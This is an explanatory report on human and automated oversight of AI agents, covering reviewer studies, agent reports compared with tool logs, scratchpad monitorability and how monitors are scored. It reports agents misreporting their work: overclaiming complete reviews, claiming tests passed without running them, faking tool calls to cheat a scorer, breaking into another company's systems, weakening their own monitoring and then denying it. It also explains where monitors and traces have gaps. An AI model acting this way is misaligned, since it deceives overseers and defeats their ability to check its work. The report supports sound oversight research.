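| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

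Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the plain trace. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 73 to 77 percent, only because with the new interface they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the plain trace.

An acceptance had a likelihood ratio of (11/24) / (22/24), or 0.50, with the plain trace and 0.46 with the new interface. Acceptance was therefore a much better check than approval in Anthropic's permission trial, where the ratio was 0.89. It is still a weak check if the agent is often wrong. In this study, about a third of the answers that people accepted were incorrect.

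The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the plain trace, people who accepted a wrong answer felt noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. An operator using the plain trace who took a second look whenever they felt unsure would therefore have had a good chance of catching some of the wrong answers.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the list showed a tick. One participant distrusted the ticks, saying the display always seemed completely certain. Ticks from an independent checker might be more useful, but this study did not test them.

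All of these effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they would never put in that much effort in everyday use.

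### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. Half of the 12 participants gave this reason at least once. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

An agent's process is nearly as likely to look reasonable when its answer is wrong as when it is right. In the aquarium task, the agent set out to find the ticket prices, found the pass prices, multiplied and subtracted, but it guessed the youth price. Its plan would have looked the same if it had found that price. Most failures in these studies were in how the agent carried out a single step, and a summary such as "looked up ticket prices" describes a good lookup and a bad one equally well. Judging the plan therefore gives almost no evidence of this kind of error (a likelihood ratio close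 to 1), however carefully the reviewer reads it.

A trace also records the path the agent took, so it contains little about the sources the agent never opened or the section it never scrolled to. One participant in the third study trusted that the agent had searched completely but could verify only individual facts. A participant in the second study felt that citations led readers to follow the same path as the agent, when the web might hold several conflicting answers.

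Reviewers also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants verified things like arithmetic, and several compared the screenshots with the text. These checks usually pass, which can make reviewers feel they have been thorough when the error is somewhere else, such as in a price that the agent guessed and then multiplied correctly.

Independent research does not necessarily help. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* reports an experiment in which people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking online themselves, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked for evidence to support the answer they already had.

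The process can still be useful to a reviewer. Participants also found errors by noticing a missing step or a source they would not have used. Finding errors seems to depend on whether they compared the agent's steps with what the task required or only asked whether the steps made sense.

### Code that passes its tests

Code should be easier to review than web research, because the reviewer can run it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each solution had to pass automated checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

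The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which made the code wrong but did not make the checks fail. One person did not start their last task, so there were 71 silent defects in total. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39 percent.

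Participants who missed a silent defect rarely realized it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, all participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round they fixed more silent defects, 18 of 35 compared with 10 of 36, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

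In a larger experiment with similar results, Kaufman and Murali (2026, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers were right about 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. If each judgment is a simple yes or no, the likelihood ratio of accepting an incorrect assertion versus a correct one is 0.51 / 0.74, or 0.69. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit.

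The 39 percent in the silent-defect study depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room. It used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged a class ending at ten with one starting at ten. Average confidence on the scheduling task was 4.08.

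Skill with Python also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people checked it.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues followed each of the 71 cases through the stages of a successful check:

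| Stage reached | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, including reading the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

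Laziness explains little of this, since participants did extra checking in all but six cases. The largest loss came at the next stage, where participants in 23 cases did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for.

The billing task shows why generic checks achieve so little. The function was supposed to add up each customer's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations, but it ignored refunds as well. The supplied example would give the expected result with or without the defect, so running it again had a likelihood ratio of 1. Testing a cancelled charge was more thoughtful but would not have helped either, because the function handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund settles the question, because the total should be zero but isn't if the function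 ignores refunds.

People who produced such evidence recognized the defect in 30 of 35 cases. In the other five, the output exposed the defect, but they did not see what it meant.

The second round went better because people checked more precisely. They did extra checking about as often as before, in 32 of 35 cases compared with 33 of 36, but it led them to the defect more often. Practice or suspicion could explain this. One participant who had failed a task in the first round began to think that the questions contained traps. Such suspicion is useful in an experiment where two thirds of the tasks start with faulty code, but it would be harder to maintain with an agent that is nearly always right.

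### Attention after a visible failure

That suspicion may fade quickly. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent, much as testers in the permission trial became less careful after a run of harmless prompts.

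This result calls for a lot of caution because the 11 cases came from only six people. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, but they call it suggestive, not conclusive. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the obvious fault. If the extra alertness had only worn off, performance should have returned to roughly that level. It fell to 9 percent instead, which suggests that chance, or something about those six people, exaggerated the drop.

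### Time, gaze and heart rate

If a system could detect, by observing a reviewer, whether they were really checking the work, it could ask for a second opinion when they had only glanced at it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' keystrokes and cursor movements, tracked their eyes with smart glasses, and measured their heart rate and breathing with a watch.

Time spent on a task was among the clearest signs of whether a participant had found the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went to repairing the code and testing it again. Time is also a poor guide for comparing tasks. Participants fixed the most defects in the billing task, which had the shortest average time at 6.1 minutes, but nearly all of them missed the problem in the scheduling task,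 where they spent 8.7 minutes.

Successful reviewers also spent more of the task without typing, 62 percent compared with 43 percent for those who missed the defect, although keystroke rate did not distinguish the two groups. They were probably reading or thinking during the pauses, but a keyboard log cannot show whether they were paying attention.

Across all participants, those who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often than those who missed it, with 147 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per minute compared with 167. The pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, who made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. The overall difference therefore probably reflected who the better reviewers were, and was weak evidence of when any one of them was paying attention. Heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably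 between successful and unsuccessful checks. Signs of physical arousal declined gradually during the session, perhaps because people were getting used to the laboratory.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) also found that people can look at code for longer without examining it more closely. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners to review human-written code, with some passages labeled as the work of an AI model. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent when the code was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time was worthwhile.

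Asking people how thorough they had been worked somewhat better than asking how confident they were. The same 16 people rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed than for the one they missed. The ratings did not help compare one person with another. A supervisor would need to know how a reviewer usually answers to interpret a score of 3, and reviewers might answer less honestly if their employer could see the ratings.

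### Reviewing afterwards and watching live

Most of these results concern work that the agent had already finished. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, participants could not affect the run, and participants in the programming study saw the code after the agent had written it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they not only reviewed the result but also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and monitored it as it worked.

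People watching an agent live can prevent damage only if they recognize when to intervene. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies that differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did much less to improve people's success at intervening once such an action was visible.

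This suggests that much of the plan's benefit comes before the run begins. Chen and colleagues also found that people needed to recognize when a particular moment called for their judgment, as well as have the controls to intervene. In the aquarium task, for example, every participant could have stopped the agent when it assumed that the family lived outside Washington, but on screen the assumption looked like any other step on a ticket page.

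People who notice a problem may simply end the task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised web agents on pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or defaults that favor the seller. Supervision made them less likely to fall for these tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, but largely because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoided the harm but left the work undone. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the live browser, much like the users of Magentic-UI.

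These laboratory figures could be too high or too low for everyday work. Participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and mistakes were far more common than a user of a good agent would expect. Both should have made them more alert. But they had little at stake. One programmer, who felt the tasks were unimportant, said they would have checked a serious one more. The agents were also older or simpler than current ones. The second Magentic-UI study used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes as basic as failing to scroll down a page. It is unclear whether people would catch the remaining mistakes, which may be rarer and harder to see.

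Checking an agent's work partway through a task can make a mistake quicker to fix, because less later work builds on it and has to be redone. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their errors, confirming the agent's work either once at the end or at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with the intermediate checks, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The time saved depends on the person noticing the error when the agent stops to ask for confirmation.

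## The agent's own account compared with its tool log

The reviewers in the laboratory studies had the whole trace or the finished code. In everyday work, a developer often returns to a stopped agent and reads only its closing report, a few sentences by the agent about its own work. The developer can check that report against the tool log, which the model does not write.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' reports, and the plans they wrote along the way, with their tool logs. The data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83 percent of them come from Claude Code. To compare prose with tool calls, the paper reduces each plan, log and report to a sequence of actions, each classified as one of six types: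 reading, writing, executing, using the network, organizing the work, or everything else.

### Three measures on a six-step session

An invented version of the auth.ts task shows how the measures work.

| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read auth.ts, edit it, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Read auth.ts, read the test file, run the tests (three fail), read a settings file, edit auth.ts, read auth.ts again | read, read, execute, read, write, read |
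| Report | "I edited auth.ts and ran the tests." | write, execute |

Two of the measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / steps in the plan

The longest series shared by plan and log has two steps, such as "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

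Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − log entries matched by a claim / all log entries

The report's two claims match the edit and the test run, so omission is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / claims in the report − LCS(report, log) / claims in the report

The plan lists "write, execute" in that order. The log contains both steps in the opposite order, so only one counts. Repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5.

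Each half of this report is true, but a reader would probably conclude that the agent tested its edit. The tests ran before the edit, so nobody knows whether the new code passes. If the agent had written "I ran the tests, then edited auth.ts", omission would still be 0.67 but repair would be −0.5.

### What the reports left out

Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the actions the report implied. They scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and invented items. The average score was 0.202, so the model could reconstruct little of the log from the report alone.

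Both numbers depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so even a sentence like "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, which puts omission at 0.93 or higher. The actual median was 0.949, so a typical report covered nearly as much as the measure allows. Likewise, a reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would get an F1 of 0.13, close to the median of 0.143. The model also had instructions not to fill in actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, while a human reader would assume that the agent opened a file before editing it.

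Agents abandoned 28 percent of the steps they had planned. Repair, the drift of the report towards the plan, was positive in 39 percent of sessions and tended to be higher when the work departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). Reports of sessions that departed from the plan therefore tended to resemble the plan more than the work.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, though. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair cannot be above zero. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher repair can go. A report may also list its main result first without implying that it happened first. The drift may well be real, but 0.55 probably overstates it.

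Neither measure would help an operator much in deciding which sessions to inspect. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00). Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions with such corrections, a gap so small that the paper's abstract treats it as no difference.

### When an omission is a fault

A summary has to omit things, and most developers would rather not read about fifty file searches. An omission is a fault when the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure cannot identify these omissions, because it gives a skipped test and a repeated file read the same weight.

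In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The tool calls showed which files each agent had opened. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs.

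In 52.8 percent of the reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. It did not mention the gap in 27.5 percent and admitted it in 19.6 percent. If the agent never admits a gap after a complete review, a report without an admission is about 0.80 times as likely after an incomplete review as after a complete one. Reading such a report would lower the probability that the agent had skipped a file from 68 percent to 63 percent. An operator could find out whether it had by comparing the list of files with the tool log, as long as the log included any work the agent had handed to other agents.

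The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77 percent, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

These rates should not be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and tedious, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

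### How often reports are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but that part of their study failed validation. When simple rules could not match a claim to an action, a language model decided whether the log supported it. The researchers checked 99 of these decisions by hand and found support for 36 of the claims, while the model had found support for 66. The researchers and the model agreed in 56 percent of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

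The model had judged 35.3 percent of all claims to be unsupported. Because it did poorly in the check, that figure is weak evidence of how often agents make false claims, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it. In one hand-checked example, an agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another, an agent announced a new pull request, but the log contained only commands for viewing existing work.

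Developers do notice misreporting. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, usually by presenting partial or unchecked work as complete. A developer might read that a button now works, try it, and find that it does not. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, sometimes while reporting that it had followed it.

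Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even though the overall rate of problems fell. The increase was not statistically significant within editor-based tools alone or command-line tools alone. Part of it may come from growing use of command-line agents, for which misreporting is a larger share of complaints (27 percent, compared with 20).

The 22.6 percent is a share of complaints, so it leaves out every false report that the developer believed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by sampling reports at random from SWE-chat and checking them against the earlier records of the same session. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of the unsupported claims may still have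 been true. The three studies are not independent, because SWE-chat supplied about a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions and all of the sessions in the other two.

Reports are far more accurate when the agent's work has a clear right answer. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents wrote mathematics in a form a computer can check, and 2,959 of their 2,969 final reports of success or failure were correct. All ten errors were false claims of success. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, which probably leaves an agent less room for optimism than a task such as improving a login page.

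Software can do much of the tedious work of comparing a report with the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a checklist of common reporting errors. It flagged 87 percent of the unfaithful claims and about 2 percent of the faithful ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a claim was unfaithful by about 39, and the absence of a flag multiplied them by 0.13. When the same model was simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, without the checklist, it caught 60 percent of them and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the faithful ones. The detector may be less accurate elsewhere, because the researchers who defined its checklist also labeled the claims used to test it.

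### Asking a paused agent what it did

An operator who doubts a report will usually ask the agent about it. The harness adds the question to the context, and the model writes an answer the same way it writes any other text. If the question is about an action, the tool calls are normally still in the context, so the model can look them up. After compaction they may be gone, and the model may be working from a summary that contains the original mistake.

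A specific question can lead an agent to check and correct its own account. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent listed the folder, found the 6 original files and 4 new ones, and corrected the total to 10.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time, and one case in ten took more than half an hour. The researchers selected cases in which the agent eventually admitted the problem, so their data cannot show how often an agent admits a mistake when challenged. Some agents do not. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*,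 2026).

A question can be valuable even if the agent's answer is not, because it may lead the agent to check something. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined 162 messages that a person sent to coding agents that were trying to speed up low-level code. Every large improvement followed a question that moved the agent to a different part of the problem or rejected a limit it had claimed, and none followed a message that gave the agent information it lacked. The agent could have made the decisive measurements at any earlier step, but had no reason to.

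Asking the auth.ts agent to run the tests again and show the output adds an entry to the tool log, while asking it "Did the tests pass?" may only produce another sentence like the one in the report.

### Asking it why

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions because the tool log does not record them. The scratchpad may record them, although models do not always write down what influenced their decisions. If the agent gives a reason afterward, it may be a plausible explanation inferred from the transcript, as an outside reader might infer one.

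People also give inaccurate accounts of their own behavior. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments published by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them. The survey calls the evidence that language models have special access to their own internal states mixed.

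The best evidence that stated reasons are useful comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an explanation. Another model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, for instance about an older patient. It made one prediction with the explanation and one without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

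gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the gain would be 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information that an outsider could not have worked out.

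But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

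These were single questions rather than long tasks, but an operator can use the same method. Suppose an agent explains that it skipped a test because the test needs a network connection. If that is the real reason, the agent should also have skipped the other tests that need one, and the tool log will show whether it did.

Researchers have also tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes notice and name it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results may not show introspection. In one type of experiment they re-examined, models had to detect tampering with their internal states.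 The models could not reliably distinguish this from changes to the input text, so they may only have noticed that something was odd. In another, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well.

This dispute matters less to an operator than it may seem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four requirements for a genuine introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that dependence must be internal rather than pass through text the model has already written, and the report must come from some representation of the state itself. An operator who asks which files the agent changed needs only an accurate answer, which the agent can give by reading its own history. If the operator asks why the agent changed them, the answer must also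 depend on the real cause. Evidence that a model can notice an inserted concept does not show that it can explain a decision it made forty steps earlier.

Pressing an agent for its reasons can lead it to reveal more and also to make more false claims. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had confidential reasons for steering a staffing decision, and compared their answers to a neutral colleague with their answers to one who demanded the real reason. With the demanding colleague, the share of agents that revealed a confidential preference rose from 18 to 34 percent, and the share that made false claims rose from 13 to 30 percent. In each condition, about a quarter of the agents avoided deception. Most coding agents have no secret to protect, so these figures may not apply to them. Still, an operator who keeps asking until the agent gives a satisfying reason cannot assume that reason is true.

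### Training models to admit faults

Developers can try to train agents to answer more honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal, so a denial had a likelihood ratio of 1. After the training, its answers separated sessions with a hidden goal from those without one almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 and at most 1 percent false admissions. These figures imply that it admitted the goal in roughly 96 percent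 of the sessions that had one, so a denial had a likelihood ratio of about 0.04.

Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking openly what the secret goal was, which led to more denials. Asking whether the model had done anything harmful also worked less well, partly because some of the hidden goals were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

This result is limited in an important way because the hidden goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model could read it when asked. An agent that picked up a bad habit during training has no such text to consult. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) addresses this harder case by training a small add-on that makes a model describe behavior it learned in training. The method detected all seven implanted behaviors, while an earlier method missed some and consistently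 described wrong ones instead. The new method still sometimes reports behaviors the model doesn't have, and it requires both the model and its training data, so an ordinary user could not apply it at a pause.

A model trained to be honest in one setting may not be honest in another. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI got its o3 model to make fewer false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6 percent of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Nobody questioned those agents afterwards, and they might have admitted the gaps if asked.

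### A command is not its effect

The tool log is more reliable than the agent's own account, but it records commands and their output, which can differ from what the commands achieve. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done. It had taken all of these steps, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user cared about had not changed. In another case, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running.

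The agent's choice of commands also determines some of what the log contains. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. An operator reading the log would have seen real output and could easily have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

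In rarer cases, the log itself may be false. It is an independent check only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

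### Records from the operating system

An operator can get a more independent record from the operating system. Programs normally have to go through its core, the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A technology called eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to these events. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to record, from outside the agent, the messages between the agent and the model and what the agent's programs do on the machine.

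A command like `python3 setup.py` may leave only one entry in the tool log, but a system-level trace could list the programs the script started, the files it opened and the servers it contacted. If the script read a file of passwords and connected to an unfamiliar address, the trace would show both, even if the script printed nothing.

It can be hard to work out which of the agent's decisions caused which event. A tracer can follow the chain of programs, since each one records which program started it, but this fails if the agent writes a script to disk and an unrelated scheduler runs it an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model a label inside the kernel. The label spreads to the programs, files and network connections that result from the exchange. When the scheduler opens the script, the label on the file connects the new program to the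 original exchange.

These traces have gaps too. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks programs and files in a similar way, can lose its records when the machine restarts or runs very short of memory. It does not yet track network connections or several of the ways programs pass data to each other. It also records activity without the instructions that led to it, so it can show that a program deleted a folder but not whether the user asked for that. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch the tracing off.

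Even a complete trace of the developer's machine doesn't record what happens on other systems. For the deployment that was reported as healthy, a local trace would have shown a successful connection to the hosting service. To find the error, the operator would have had to check which version the live server was running. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises people whose agent has been stopped to compare its actions with the intended work and review any changes already made, because stopping an agent does not undo them.

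## Reading the scratchpad of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

Tool logs and system traces record what an agent did, but an operator may also need to know why. A deleted test looks the same in a log whether the agent thought the test was obsolete or wanted to get rid of a failure. The scratchpad, where the model writes its reasoning before it acts, is the most likely place to find the reason in plain words. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), the policy expert Peter Wildeford says that reading the scratchpads of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

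OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it sticks more closely to what its developers and users want. The overview also says that Astra is harder to monitor, because its scratchpad is less likely to contain incriminating information.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it has to produce its next token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a person reading the scratchpad can see part of the computation.

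Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter in the scratchpads of small open models solving math problems. They had the model finish the problem 50 times from each point in the text and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

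They called a step consequential if it very probably changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one such step. This was less common in responses to easier problems, where more of the text made little difference to the answer.

What counts as hard depends on the model, and the threshold is much higher for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on competition math problems that the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Sol could solve about half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve about half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

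How much an operator can learn about misbehavior from the scratchpad depends more on how hard the misbehavior is than on how hard the task is. An agent may need many written steps to trace a login bug through several files, but hardly any to decide to loosen the test instead, so it could do that without ever mentioning it. The scratchpad should reveal more about schemes that take a lot of planning than about simple shortcuts.

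### Faithfulness and monitorability

A scratchpad is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to tell whether the model is doing some specified thing, such as cheating on a test. The two often go together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked an open model why Pope Urban II discussed Jerusalem, and it correctly chose an answer about pilgrimages. When they added that a Stanford professor favored an answer about trade routes, the model switched to that answer. A second model, acting as a monitor, read 22 such cases and correctly identified all 11 in which the hint had changed the answer. The monitor could have done this without the scratchpad, because it also had the correct answer, and the model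 gave the professor's answer in every changed case and the correct one in every other. Most of the scratchpads mentioned the professor, but seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed, so nobody knows whether the scratchpads described that effect accurately.

A reader can also misjudge a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In the same paper, a model wrote that hidden null characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same character. A jury of three language models accepted it despite having the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. Across 59 such analyses, the jury gave the right grade 42 percent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. A more faithful scratchpad would not have helped, because the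 jury could not judge the argument.

An operator deciding whether to stop an agent mostly needs monitorability. Faithfulness becomes more important when the operator wants to correct the agent and resume it. If the agent writes that it skipped a test because the network was down, but actually skipped it because the test was failing, fixing the network will not change its behavior.

### How researchers score monitorability

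OpenAI has an agent carry out a task and then asks a monitor a question about it. In some tests, the researchers plant a hint in the prompt, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer. Other tests use math problems that have only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took, or use coding tasks and ask whether the agent cheated. The monitor may see only the scratchpad, only the actions, or both. OpenAI compares its verdicts with the known facts and combines two rates into one score:

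g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the good runs, and flipping a coin would score 0.25.

The score treats missed cases and false alarms alike, so it is a poor guide to how strongly a single flag indicates trouble. A monitor with a hit rate of 73 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also score 0.72. A flag from that monitor would multiply the odds of trouble by 73, compared with 8 for the first monitor.

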